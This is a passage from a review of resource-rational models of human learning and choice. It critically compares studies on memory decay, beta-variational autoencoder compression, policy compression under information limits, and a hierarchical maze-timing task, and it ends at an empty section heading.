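| Phishing emails | Learned too slowly | Learned too slowly | Too accurate from the start | Best fit |

The gain over the basic agent came from the neural networks. Every version either had the fading memory or learned from an agent that had it, so the experiments don't show whether forgetting helped. In the first two experiments, the network compressed each image to nine numbers, so a human-like limit on representation may have contributed to the gain.

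The phishing result may simply reflect averaging. The value-predicting network was more accurate than people and the memory agent learned too slowly, so an even mixture of the two could land near human performance even if neither part worked the way people do. The score can't rule this out, because it measures how close the model's accuracy is to the person's, not whether they misjudged the same emails.

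### Comparisons with learners that have no built-in forgetting

A comparison with learners that don't forget would be more informative. *Credit Assignment* (2023) compares instance-based agents with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, in a navigation task with delayed feedback. On one measure of success, the instance-based agents followed people's learning curve more closely, while the Q-learning agents started worse than people and often finished better. But the Q-learning agents came closer to people's rate of optimal play.

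In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared a fading-memory model with three ordinary machine-learning methods. They asked 335 people to guess how an AI system would classify items such as wines, given five attributes of each. One group saw no explanation of the AI's decisions, a second saw how important each attribute was to the decision, and a third saw signed scores that also showed which label each attribute favoured. Participants studied ten examples before the test.

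The memory model stored the examples with a decay rate of 0.5. It could ignore some attributes and use any of several strategies that the researchers identified by asking 20 students to think aloud. The comparison models were a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method (which copies the labels of the most similar examples) and a small neural network. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood (guessing scores 0.693) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each setting the modeller adjusts. Lower values are better for both.

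| What people saw | Memory model: log score | Best rival: log score | Memory model: BIC | Best rival: BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.47 | 0.58 (nearest neighbour) | 26.0 | 26.7 (nearest neighbour) |
| Importance scores | 0.38 | 0.59 (nearest neighbour) | 25.8 | 27.0 (nearest neighbour) |
| Signed scores | 0.31 | 0.43 (neural network) | 25.7 | 21.3 (neural network) |

The memory model has a better log score than the neural network in all three conditions. After the penalty for adjustable settings, its lead is small in two conditions, and it clearly loses in the third.

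Even the memory model's lead in log score is weak evidence for forgetting. Rawshan and colleagues fitted the model to each person's 18 answers in a test session and scored it on those same answers, so they did not test it on held-out data. The rival models were trained on the AI's labels for the ten examples, and only their general settings were tuned to human answers. None was a flexible network trained on a large set of human choices. When the signed scores were on the screen, the memory model could add them up, so its lead on those trials can't have come from a fading memory.

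When Rawshan and colleagues raised the activation that a memory needed for retrieval, the model forgot more and classified fewer items correctly.

Other researchers want to keep the memory mechanism because it is useful, whether or not it resembles a person's. Poovendran, Stocco and Bushnell (2026), in *AIBL*, replaced features listed by hand with neural network codes and set unfamiliar cases aside until similar ones appeared. On machine-learning tasks, their agent was 6 to 17 percentage points more accurate than older instance-based versions. They did not test whether the new codes made the agent's choices more like a person's.

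## Compressing what the agent sees

Malloy and Gonzalez tested agents on coloured shapes, and some of the agents worked from a neural network's compressed summary of each picture. The network was a beta-variational autoencoder, which lets a researcher set how much it stores about a picture. Limiting what it stores is a way to imitate the shopper who remembers "a few eggs" but not how many. If people choose from compressed summaries, an agent with similarly compressed ones should make some of the same mistakes.

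### How a beta-variational autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a neural network in two halves. The encoder turns a picture into a short list of numbers, and the decoder reconstructs an approximation of the picture from that list. Training adjusts both halves to make the copy resemble the original. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each number instead of an exact value, and the decoder receives numbers drawn at random from those ranges. The wider the spreads, the more the ranges for similar pictures overlap, and the more often the decoder confuses those pictures.

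The beta version charges for precision. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\ln p(x|z)\big]-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where x is the picture, z is the list of numbers and q(z|x) is the range that the encoder gives for that picture. The first term rises as the decoder gives the original picture a higher probability. In the second term, $D_{KL}$ measures how far the encoder's range departs from p(z), a standard range with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 that is the same for every picture. A number that always keeps this standard range costs nothing, but it also reveals nothing about the picture. A number with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5 costs about 1.2 bits, and one with a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.1 costs about 5.5. The weight β sets the price of each bit. At zero, storage is free, and at 1 the network is an ordinary variational autoencoder.

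The trade-off comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory concerned with how accurate a copy can be for a given number of bits. According to *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* (2025), researchers can't apply the theory directly to learning from images, and the network approximates it.

Suppose the pictures show the insides of fridges. Half of the fridges contain a large milk carton, and half contain a small piece of mouldy cheese. Storing either fact takes one bit, which is 0.69 in the natural-logarithm units of the formula. Knowing about the carton raises the log-probability of the picture by 40, because the carton covers many pixels. Knowing about the mould raises it by only 2. At β = 1, the penalty for storing each fact is 0.69, so the network stores both. At β = 10, the penalty is 6.9, which is more than the mould adds, so the network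 stores only the carton. At β = 100, the penalty is 69, and the network drops the carton too. As β rises, the network first drops the details that change the picture least, even if, like the mould, they could make someone ill.

In *The geometry of efficient codes*, D'Amato, Lancia and Pezzulo (2024) studied what such networks lose. They trained networks on 200,000 pictures of two vertical bars, one above the other, each in one of 13 horizontal positions. A network that could store 10 nats of information (about 14 bits) encoded both positions. When the capacity was 0.3 nats (less than half a bit), the codes clustered around four typical pictures: both bars on the left, both on the right, and the two mixed cases. These codes kept roughly whether each bar was on the left or right but lost its exact position.

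Some of their networks also had to classify the pictures, for example by whether the two bars lined up. At every capacity, these networks rebuilt the pictures less accurately than a network that only rebuilt them, because the capacity used for classifying was no longer available for the rest of the picture.

### Adding a term for usefulness

A person deciding what to eat would do better to store the mould than the carton. Malloy and Sims, in *Modelling Visual Decision Making Using a Variational Autoencoder*, therefore added a small second network that predicts from the code how much an option is worth. Its error becomes part of what training minimises:

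$$\text{loss}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(x|z)\big]+\beta\,D_{KL}+\upsilon\,\big(\hat{u}(z)-u\big)^2$$

The true value of the option is u, the prediction is $\hat{u}(z)$, and υ sets how much a wrong prediction matters. Suppose a fridge is worth 1 if the cheese is good and 0 if it is mouldy. If the network doesn't store whether the cheese is mouldy, its best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25. At υ = 1,000, that error adds 250 to the loss. Storing the fact adds only 69, even at β = 100, so the network should now store it. Storing the carton would still add more to the loss than it removes.

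Malloy and Sims simulated a choice between two jars of 16 marbles. A random marble from the chosen jar earns 8 points if it is grey, 4 if green, 2 if red and 1 if blue. In their example, the marbles total 46 points in one jar and 48 in the other, but scores from the second jar vary more. A risk-averse person might still choose the first jar. The table shows each jar's value under different models.

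| Model | Safer jar (true value 46) | Riskier jar (true value 48) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 100, with usefulness term | 48.2 | 42.1 |
| β = 100, without it | 45.6 | 47.8 |
| β = 1, with usefulness term | 46.6 | 47.8 |
| β = 1, without it | 41.3 | 44.8 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 47 | 45 |

Only the network with both a strong compression penalty and the usefulness term valued the safer jar more. Malloy and Sims did not build risk aversion into this network, whereas they chose the prospect-theory parameter values to show it. The networks with β = 100 also rebuilt pictures more accurately than those with β = 1, despite compressing them more. Malloy and Sims attribute this to better generalisation to jars outside the training set.

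This was a simulation, with no human choices to predict. Malloy and Sims say that β and υ were larger than would suit human behaviour and that this exaggerated the gap between the two jars. Prospect theory would also be hard to beat on human data, because it predicts well how people value lotteries.

### Efficient coding and fast learning

The usefulness term is based on efficient coding, the idea that a mind with limited capacity should use that capacity where it most improves performance. Sims (2018) used this idea to explain why people are less likely to treat two things alike the more the things differ. Bates and Jacobs (2020) propose that the need to compress data shapes both perception and visual memory.

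In reinforcement learning, efficient coding means pursuing reward with the simplest representation that is sufficient. *Minimal cross-trial generalization in learning the representation of an odor-guided choice task* gives the example of two campus cafeterias with the same menu. A learner that represents them as one place has less to store and learns faster, because a tasty salad at the first cafeteria is a reason to try the second.

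Malloy, Klinger and colleagues (2023), in *Learning in Factored Domains with Information-Constrained Visual Representations*, simulated this kind of learning with photographs of celebrities. A face with glasses was worth 25 points, a face with a hat 50, and a face with both 75, while a face with neither was worth nothing. The networks first learned, without any rewards, to compress about 220,000 faces into codes made up of numbers. They then chose between pairs of new faces by learning a simple rule that linked the numbers in a face's code to its points. Networks with shorter codes learned the rule sooner because there were fewer possible rules to try, and the network with the shortest code consistently picked the better face after only two experiences. But networks with shorter codes also rebuilt faces less accurately, because their codes had less room for detail.

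As the networks learned the rewards, their codes for faces with similar values became more alike. Malloy and colleagues compare this to acquired equivalence, in which people learn to treat two things as equivalent because they lead to the same outcome. Braunitzer, Őze and colleagues (2017), in *The development of acquired equivalence from childhood to adulthood*, measured the effect in 265 people aged 3 to 52. The face simulation shows that a compressed code can produce a similar effect, but Malloy and colleagues didn't fit the simulation to people's choices. The simulation's main result is the trade-off between fast learning and accurate copying.

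*Humans learn generalizable representations through efficient coding*, published in Nature Communications in 2025, tested the principle on people in two experiments. Conventional reinforcement learning models generalised less well than the participants, while models that also favoured simple representations reached human-level performance. This is evidence that conventional models need something more to generalise as well as people do. But a learner that keeps a separate value for every picture has little means of generalising, so it is easier to beat than a large network that has learned from other pictures which ones are alike.

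### Tests against human choices

People's memory for pictures seems to adapt to the task. In *Adaptive allocation of human visual working memory capacity*, Bates, Lerch and colleagues (2019) taught people to sort images into categories and found that their visual memory became more sensitive to the feature that mattered for sorting. The usefulness term predicts this kind of change.

In *Efficient visual representations for learning and decision making* (2025), Malloy and Sims tested their own model against human behaviour in one type of decision-making experiment and one type of learning experiment. They argue that people's representations serve two goals that can conflict: remembering a picture accurately and choosing well. They say the model explains how quickly people learn and generalise, as well as several common biases in their decisions.

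In the thesis *Resource-rational cognitive modelling*, Malloy (2022) also applied the approach to human data, from an earlier visual learning task and two new experiments that combined learning, judging value and noticing changes in a picture. The model accounted for details of people's behaviour better than related methods did. But Malloy credits the improvement to combining perception, memory, learning and choice in one system, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression.

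Malloy, Du and colleagues, in *Generative Environment-Representation Instance-Based Learning*, came closer to testing the limit itself. They gave an instance-based agent codes from six different networks and compared its learning with that of 22 people, who each made 500 choices while trying to find the one rewarded feature. Two of the networks provided something close to a comparison with and without the limit. Both were generative adversarial networks, in which one half makes fake pictures and the other is trained to tell them from real ones, but one used codes of 100 numbers and the other codes of 3. The agent's learning was more like people's when it used the shorter codes.

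The network with the 3-number code also had fewer internal features, 8 instead of 64, so the network's smaller size may explain part of the difference. The pattern was similar for two transformer networks, but these differed in their training tasks as well as their code sizes. The ordinary and beta-variational autoencoders, the one pair designed to differ in how strongly training penalises information in the code, did not follow the trend. Malloy and colleagues point out that both already compress their input.

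They also compared the agents with 60 people who had to apply what they had learned about shapes to coloured and textured shapes. Most of the agents with network codes transferred their learning better than the version with hand-listed features. The best one used a transformer's attention values as its code, and its final rewards matched people's whether the network had trained on plain shapes, coloured shapes or the full patterns. Malloy and Gonzalez later wrote that this work showed information-constrained methods like the beta-variational autoencoder to be the most accurate. This overstates the result, because an attention-based network did best on transfer and the beta-variational autoencoder was an exception to the trend towards smaller codes.

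### Eighty-six networks and photographs of objects

The networks in these experiments with shapes trained on at most 27 artificial patterns, but people outside the laboratory have to choose between things they have never seen before. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) tested 86 networks that other researchers had already trained. They used photographs of objects and animals, and no photograph was repeated.

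In one task, 91 people delivered 120 pictured gifts to two dinosaurs with opposite tastes, and learned from feedback which dinosaur liked what. In the other, 82 people made 60 choices between two pictures and then saw how many points each was worth. Depending on the group, the rule was how metallic, food-related or animal-related the pictured object was rated. The ratings came from a list of 49 features that other researchers had derived from people's judgements of which objects are alike.

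Demircan and colleagues took each network's code for the pictures and left it unchanged. A simple linear model learned to predict the right dinosaur or the points from the code, using only the trials that the participant had already seen. They then measured how well its estimates predicted what the participant did on the next trial. The score was

$$R^2=1-\frac{L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{random}}}$$

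where each L is a negative log-likelihood. A model that guesses scores 0, and one that halves the guesser's average of 0.69 per choice scores 0.5. They held out trials rather than people, so the score doesn't measure how well a code would predict someone new.

All but one of the 86 codes predicted people's choices better than guessing. The best came from versions of CLIP, a type of network introduced by OpenAI in 2021 that learns to give a photograph and its caption similar codes. CLIP networks took the top seven places in the dinosaur task and the top six in the points task. Several predicted people's choices better than the 49 features that defined the right answers did. A code can do this only if it leads the linear model to make some of the same errors as people, and Demircan and colleagues found trials on which CLIP and the participants made the same wrong choice.

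No one had limited the CLIP networks to make them more human-like. They also had the most training data, between 400 million and 2 billion pictures. Demircan and colleagues correlated several properties of the vision networks with how well each network fit the human data. They also compared networks trained on the same pictures, some with CLIP's method and some with SimCLR, which uses no captions and learns to match two altered versions of the same picture.

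| Property | Correlation with fit to people | Trained on the same pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the features that defined the task | 0.67 | SimCLR higher |
| Number of training pictures | 0.52 | Equal |
| Number of adjustable values in the network | 0.48 | Compared at equal sizes |
| Separation between kinds of object | 0.29 | SimCLR higher |
| Intrinsic dimensionality | −0.32 | SimCLR lower |
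| Fit to people | – | CLIP better |

Intrinsic dimensionality is the number of independent directions in which the codes vary. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three dimensions, but two numbers are enough to locate a point on it. The negative correlation means that networks with more compact codes tended to predict people better, which could support the view that compression helps.

When trained on the same pictures as CLIP, SimCLR produced codes that were more compact, separated objects better and were more like the features that defined the task, yet they predicted people worse at every size. So none of these properties explains CLIP's lead. The number of pictures doesn't explain it either, although more pictures clearly went with a better fit across the whole set of networks. Networks trained with both methods at once did best. Demircan and colleagues note that captions may carry information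 that the altered pictures lack, so CLIP's lead could come from what the captions contain rather than from the method.

The link between compactness and fit was also strongest among the CLIP networks. Earlier studies disagree about this link. Demircan and colleagues cite one study in which networks with higher-dimensional codes better predicted activity in the visual cortex, and another that found no relationship.

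They also tested networks that other researchers had made more human-like. One method trained networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people consider important. Two others adjusted the codes to match people's judgements of similarity. None improved the predictions consistently, and one of the similarity methods, DreamSim, made them worse. These methods don't add a limit, but the results show that a code can become more human-like by one measure without predicting people's choices better in a new task.

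### How to compare compressed and uncompressed codes

Demircan and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimensionality of each network's code after training, which is roughly the number of directions in which the code varies. β instead controls how many bits a code holds, and a code can lose bits without losing dimensions. When D'Amato and colleagues cut a network's capacity from 10 units to 0.3, its code became less precise but still varied in two directions, one for each bar. A low intrinsic dimensionality is therefore poor evidence about the kind of limit that Malloy and Sims propose.

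A direct comparison would put an adjustable bottleneck between a CLIP code and the linear model that learns the task. Researchers could then raise β from zero, keeping everything else the same, and see whether the predictions for Demircan and colleagues' 173 participants improved. They would have to choose β on some participants and score it on others, so that the model didn't get credit just for having an extra setting. Adding the usefulness term afterwards could show whether any gain came from storing less or from storing what mattered for reward.

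The same test could start from a network trained on much less data, since CLIP's hundreds of millions of captioned pictures are far from human experience. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, developed a training method that compresses natural images layer by layer, without labels, to see whether human-like visual features can emerge from limited data. Training an ordinary beta-variational autoencoder on a small set of photographs might not be enough. In *Disentangling Generativity in Visual Cognition*, strongly constrained versions couldn't rebuild combinations of features withheld from training, such as blue circles. Demircan and colleagues' participants saw a new picture on every trial, so a network that failed on new combinations would be at a disadvantage.

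Even a value of β that predicts people well may not describe a fixed human limit. *Beyond Suboptimality* (Tanrıkulu, 2025) argues from three experiments that people use simple representations when a task doesn't require more, and that their errors don't show they are incapable of richer ones. If this is right, the best β will change with the task. Researchers could check by fitting β to the dinosaur task and using the same value to predict choices in the points task.

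## Choosing with a limited number of bits

A beta-variational autoencoder loses details of a picture before the agent chooses an action, whereas policy compression limits the choice itself. The agent may see its situation perfectly, but at most a fixed number of bits of information about it can influence its actions. An agent with few bits should fall back on its usual actions, because these require no information about the situation. Lai and Gershman (2024) tested whether people do the same in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*.

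### Counting the bits

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its complexity is the mutual information between situations and actions:

$$I(S;A)=\sum_s P(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{P(a)}$$

where P(s) is how often situation s occurs, π(a|s) is the probability of action a in that situation, and P(a) is how often the agent takes action a overall. If the agent behaves the same way in every situation, each fraction equals 1, its logarithm is 0, and the policy has zero complexity. Someone who watched only the agent's actions would then learn nothing about its situation.

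Suppose a barista has two regular customers who come in equally often. One always wants coffee, the other always wants tea, and the barista starts on a drink as soon as the door opens. The right drink earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. Always making the right drink earns 1 per customer and costs 1 bit, because the drink reveals which of two equally likely people came in. A barista who never looks up is right half the time, earns 0.5 and uses 0 bits. One who is right 80% of the time with each customer earns 0.8, at a cost of

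$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.5}\approx 0.28\text{ bits}$$

The first 0.28 bits therefore add 0.3 to the reward, and the remaining 0.72 bits add only 0.2. A graph of the best possible reward for each number of bits rises steeply at first and then flattens. At 80% correct, the reward rises at a rate of 0.5 per extra bit, and at 99% the rate is only about 0.15. A barista limited to 0.28 bits can earn a reward of at most 0.8, and may earn less through carelessness.

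### Why the best policy leans on habit

A capped agent has to find the policy with the highest average reward, V, among those that stay within the cap. The usual method replaces the cap with a penalty on information, I. The agent maximises V − I/β, so each unit of information lowers its score by 1/β, and a tighter cap corresponds to a larger penalty per unit. (A larger β means less compression here, the opposite of its effect in the autoencoder.) Arumugam and colleagues instead apply the penalty to what the agent sets out to learn.

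At the best policy, no small shift of probability from one action to another improves V − I/β. Within each situation, this requires

$$\beta Q(s,a)-\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{P(a)}$$

to be the same for every action the agent uses, where Q(s,a) is the expected reward for action a in situation s. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^{*}(a\mid s)\propto P^{*}(a)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

The agent weights each action by how often it takes that action overall, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. When β is large, the choice depends mainly on reward, but as β approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 for every action and the agent does what it usually does. Because the overall action frequencies depend in turn on the policy, a computer alternates between calculating the frequencies and the policy until neither changes.

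The barista whose two customers come in equally often has no habit to rely on. Now suppose the coffee drinker comes in three times as often as the tea drinker.

| Policy | Coffee drinker gets coffee | Tea drinker gets tea | Average reward | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always make coffee | 100% | 0% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Best policy for 0.09 bits | 98% | 27% | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Same β, no habit term | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.21 |
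| Always right | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The third row is an ordinary reinforcement learner, whose formula leaves out P(a). It earns as much as the capped barista but uses more than twice as many bits. The capped barista saves bits by giving the tea drinker coffee 73% of the time. This leads to the prediction that people's mistakes should lean towards whatever they do most often, and more so when they have fewer bits available.

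### Three tasks with pictures and keys

Lai and Gershman recruited 200 people online, and each of them did three tasks. On every trial they saw one of three pictures, pressed one of three keys, usually within two seconds, and learned whether the press had earned a point. Each task had a control condition and one designed to encourage habits.

In the first task, one picture appeared on 60% of trials instead of a third. People earned more than in the control condition without using more bits. When either of the two rarer pictures appeared, both wrong keys were equally likely to pay, but people pressed the frequent picture's key more often than the other wrong key. This bias was small, with a Cohen's d (the average difference divided by how much it varied between people) of 0.25 for one picture and 0.15 for the other.

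In the second task, one key was correct for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second key that was just as good. People preferred the shared key for both of those pictures (d = 0.31 and 0.34). They also earned more than in the control condition, where each picture had its own key. Their policies were only slightly simpler than in that condition (d = 0.20), although always pressing the shared key would have been as good as any other policy and required 0 bits, so they apparently kept attending to pictures they could have ignored.

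In the third task, two pictures shared a correct key and the third had its own. In one condition, Lai and Gershman cut the time limit from two seconds to one, which reduced both complexity and reward (d = 0.50 and 0.49). People wrongly pressed the shared key for the third picture more often under the shorter limit (d = 0.32), but the mistakes that Lai and Gershman tracked on the other two pictures did not measurably increase. Those mistakes should also have increased if people had simply become clumsier.

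Lai and Gershman explain the effect of time pressure by treating choosing a key as reading a code one bit at a time. With less time, a person reads fewer bits and relies more on habit. In all three tasks, people with more complex policies took longer to respond, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67.

The evidence on memory load is weaker. Lai and Gershman reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 40 people had to learn different numbers of pictures. With more pictures to remember, the bias towards keys that were often correct grew slightly, but it grew unevenly and may not have grown at every step.

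The bias was useful for people with simple policies. Among them, those with a stronger bias gained more reward from the change of condition in the first two tasks (correlations of 0.32 and 0.79). There was no such link among people with complex policies.

The complexity of people's choices was about the same on average in the three control conditions, and people who used many bits in one task tended to use many in the others (correlations of 0.43 to 0.57). This could mean that each person has a fixed capacity, or that some people put more effort into online experiments than others. Lai and Gershman say their design can't distinguish between these explanations.

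### Eight models compared

Lai and Gershman fitted five versions of policy compression and three competing models. Two of the competing models were ordinary reinforcement learners, which learn the value of each key separately for each picture. The third combined such a learner with a working memory that records the latest outcome perfectly but fades and holds only a few pictures. This third model also has a human-like limit, so the comparison is partly between two kinds of limit.

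None of the competing models reproduced the bias towards common keys. In their simulations, more complex policies also came with faster responses, whereas people with more complex policies responded more slowly. The compression models generally had better BIC scores as well, but these scores are harder to interpret. They cover both choices and response times, and the two families of models predict response times with different equations, so part of the advantage may come from response times rather than choices. Lai and Gershman also scored the models on the same data they had fitted them to. The paper reports an average BIC gap of 7,863, but this comes from artificial data generated by one of the compression models. It shows that the method can distinguish the two families, but it doesn't measure how much better the compression models fit human behaviour.

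The five compression versions differ in how they set β. Two keep it fixed during learning and three adjust it. One of these raises β while the policy uses fewer bits than the cap, C. Another raises it while the average reward is below an aspiration level, R, the reward that would satisfy the person. The third combines the two and moves β towards

$$\frac{C-\xi}{R-\rho}$$

where ξ is the current complexity and ρ is the current average reward. If the agent has 0.6 units of capacity to spare and its reward is 0.2 short of its aspiration, β heads for 3, and the agent's actions come to depend more on the picture. If it has only 0.1 units to spare and its reward is 0.3 short, β heads for 0.33. This agent is already using most of its capacity and earning little from it, so it simplifies.

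Lai and Gershman chose the combined version because its simulated learning was most like people's. In the shared-key task, people used about the same number of bits in both conditions throughout learning, whereas the versions with only a cap or only an aspiration level predicted a growing difference. Under time pressure, people used fewer bits throughout, but the cap-only version used the same number in both conditions at first, and the aspiration-only version made the difference too small. An aspiration level also allows for people who are content with, say, 80% correct and leave some of their capacity unused.

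The win is narrow, though. Lai and Gershman write that the combined version was also best on quantitative measures, but in their supplementary figure the aspiration-only version has the lowest BIC. When they simulated data from the combined version and fitted all eight models to it, they couldn't reliably tell which compression version had produced it.

### Could the bias arise without a cap?

The aspiration-only version produces the habit bias without a fixed cap. It assumes that people prefer simpler policies and stop adding complexity once they earn enough reward. In theory this can lead to the same behaviour as a cap, because an agent that seeks the most reward it can get with 0.28 bits ends up with the same policy as one that uses the fewest bits needed to earn a reward of 0.8.

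A simpler explanation, which involves no trade-off, is that people may tend to press the key they pressed last. In the first task, the frequent picture's key was correct on 60% of trials. A person might know every answer but repeat the previous key without thinking on one trial in ten. On a rare picture, this person would wrongly press the frequent picture's key 6% of the time and the other wrong key 2% of the time. Repetition is also not a sure sign of limited capacity. In *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity*, people repeated their choices less than neural networks that performed about as well.

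Lai and Gershman accept that motor habits and similar repetition may occur alongside the bias from limited capacity. Most of their participants earned less than the best possible reward for the complexity of their policies, so limited capacity cannot explain all their errors. Lai and Gershman argue that only models that weigh reward against complexity explain the whole pattern. But none of the rival models included a tendency to repeat a key from one picture to the next, so they did not test the most obvious alternative.

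*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) did include such a tendency. Collins reanalysed seven data sets, with a total of 594 people, who learned which of three keys went with each of several pictures. One of the data sets appears to be the 40-person experiment that Lai and Gershman used. Each picture had two wrong keys, so Collins could check whether people avoided the one they had already tried. They did when they had two or three pictures to learn. With six, they mostly chose between the wrong keys without regard to the earlier feedback, and in two data sets their late mistakes were more often ones they had made before.

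The best-fitting model combined a limited-capacity working memory with a habit process. Each time a person presses a key for a picture, the habit process strengthens the link between the picture and the key, even if the key was wrong. This process can't learn the task by itself, but working memory leads the person to press the correct keys often enough for those presses to become habits. When Collins added a policy-compression term to the models, it neither improved the fit nor explained the errors.

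This result counts against policy compression, with two reservations. First, Collins's habits link a key to a particular picture, while Lai and Gershman's bias favours a key across all pictures. Second, Collins's compression term adds the average probability of a key instead of its logarithm and lets the strength vary, so the resulting policy is not quite the one the theory derives. The result doesn't favour an agent without limits either, because models without the capacity-limited working memory fitted worse. Collins therefore agrees with Lai and Gershman that people have a limit, but disagrees about where it lies.

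In Liu and Gershman (2025), *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, participants saw one of six pictures and pressed one of seven keys. Six of the keys were each the best answer to one picture, and the seventh was a safe option that always paid a small amount. As the deadline fell from two seconds to one and then to half a second, people's policies became simpler, they earned less, and they pressed the safe key more. An ordinary reinforcement learner with a falling β drifts towards pressing keys at random, while a capped agent drifts towards the safe key. A tendency to repeat earlier presses doesn't readily explain people's shift towards the safe key, because it was never the best answer to any picture.

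Thirteen participants did not behave like the capped agent. They used six or seven keys with little regard for the picture and earned less than they would have by always pressing the safe key. The others may have chosen the safe key deliberately because they knew they had no time to recognise the picture. That would be sensible whether or not the mind is limited in the number of bits it can use for a choice.

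### Predicting choices that the models had not seen

Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, scored their models on held-out choices. They ran three experiments with 100 people each. Players moved left or right down a branching tree of treasure chests, labelled from 1 to 9, and tried to collect as many points as possible. In the first experiment, some chests held a random number of points instead of the number on the label. In the second, labels further down the tree could change after each move. In the third, the game sometimes moved players in the opposite direction to the one they chose. In all three, people spent less time thinking before their first move when the game was more random.

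Lei and colleagues compared two explanations for this reduced effort. People might consider fewer chests, or they might consider the same chests but respond less to differences in value, which corresponds to a lower β. Models with a falling β predicted held-out choices best in every experiment. The best models also looked only a limited number of rows ahead and treated the labels as certain. Models that calculated expected values correctly did worse in the two experiments where Lei and colleagues could run them. When every chest was random, these models predicted no preference between left and right, but people still favoured the higher labels.

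Lei and colleagues call the falling β policy compression, but they leave out the habit term, P(a). Their choice rule is therefore that of an ordinary reinforcement learner with an adjustable β. Its success is evidence that people respond less to value when planning is less beneficial, but not that they fall back on habitual actions. All the models were small and built by hand, and they were not compared with a flexible network trained on the same players' choices.

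## A maze task in which human limits were measured and then built into networks

Lai and Gershman relied on the same choices they wanted to explain when estimating how many bits people used. A researcher can also measure a limit in a separate task and then work out how someone with that limit should behave. Howes, Lewis and Vera proposed an early version of this approach in *Rational Adaptation Under Task and Processing Constraints* (2009), starting from the same assumption as resource rationality. Deriving behaviour from people's limits narrows the predictions of general theories of the mind, which are otherwise flexible enough to fit very different results.

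Ramadan, Tang and colleagues took a similar approach with a maze in *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* (2025). They worked out which strategy people used, ran three experiments to find the limits that led people to use it, and trained neural networks with and without such limits.

### The maze and four ways to solve it

The maze is shaped like an H. A ball rolls in from above at a steady speed and becomes invisible when it reaches the crossbar. It turns left or right, and at the end of the crossbar it goes up or down to one of four exits. The player hears a click when the ball enters the crossbar, another when it turns up or down, and a third when it reaches the exit. The player must then say which exit it reached. The only clues are the times between the clicks and the lengths of the arms, which change from trial to trial. The ball takes between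 0.25 and 0.875 seconds to travel along an arm.

People misjudge time, and their errors grow in proportion to the interval. If the true interval is t, Ramadan and colleagues assume that a player perceives an interval $t_m$ with probability density

$$p(t_m\mid t)=\frac{1}{wt\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\frac{(t_m-t)^2}{2(wt)^2}}$$

where w, the Weber fraction, describes how imprecise the player is. At w = 0.15, a player's estimate of half a second is typically off by about 75 milliseconds.

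Suppose the ball takes 0.5 seconds to cross the left half of the crossbar and 0.75 seconds to cross the right half. On the left, each vertical arm takes 0.625 seconds. On the right, the upper arm takes 0.375 seconds and the lower one 0.875. If a player with w = 0.15 perceives 0.6 seconds on the crossbar, left is 1.5 times as likely as right. The table shows how likely each exit is after the third click, for two perceived times on the vertical arm.

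| Perceived time on the vertical arm | Left-up | Left-down | Right-up | Right-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 seconds | 29% | 29% | 0% | 42% |
| 0.84 seconds | 12% | 12% | 0% | 76% |

An optimal player compares all four exits at once and picks right-down in both cases. A hierarchical player settles on left as soon as the ball leaves the crossbar, then guesses between the two left exits and never reconsiders.

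A postdictive player also picks a side before an exit, but waits for the third click and adds up the probabilities of the exits on each side. This player picks the right side at 0.84 seconds but the left at 0.78 seconds, when the left exits have a combined probability of 58% against 42% for the right, even though the most likely single exit is on the right.

The counterfactual strategy starts like the hierarchical one. If neither arm on the chosen side fits the vertical time well enough, the player goes back and considers the other side. This would give the same answers as the optimal strategy if the player remembered the clicks perfectly, but a player with a noisy memory sometimes changes a right answer to a wrong one.

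### Which strategy fitted people best

Before the maze, each online player did 168 trials with a simpler maze that had only a crossbar and two exits. Ramadan and colleagues estimated each player's timing precision from these trials and used it to predict the player's choices in 540 trials of the full maze. Across 47 players, the counterfactual strategy had the best average log-likelihood on held-out trials. (MIT's *How the brain solves complicated problems* (2025), a news article about the research, reports that it fitted every participant best, but the published test compares averages.)

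Because the researchers had already measured timing precision, the optimal, hierarchical and postdictive strategies had no settings left to adjust. The counterfactual strategy had three: the threshold for going back and two numbers describing the memory noise. Part of its advantage could therefore come from simply having adjustable noise. The researchers tried one other strategy with an adjustable threshold, in which players ignore the crossbar when its two halves are hard to tell apart, and it did worse. They did not test the optimal strategy with extra noise, so they can't rule out that some players compared all four exits but did so carelessly.

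Ramadan and colleagues gathered separate evidence by tracking the eyes of four people in the laboratory. They often looked left or right before the third click, and sometimes switched sides after it. They switched most often when the two halves of the crossbar were similar in length, and more often when their early look had been towards the wrong side. Online players also took longer to answer when the crossbar was hard to judge, as they would if they were reconsidering.

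### Three experiments on the limits

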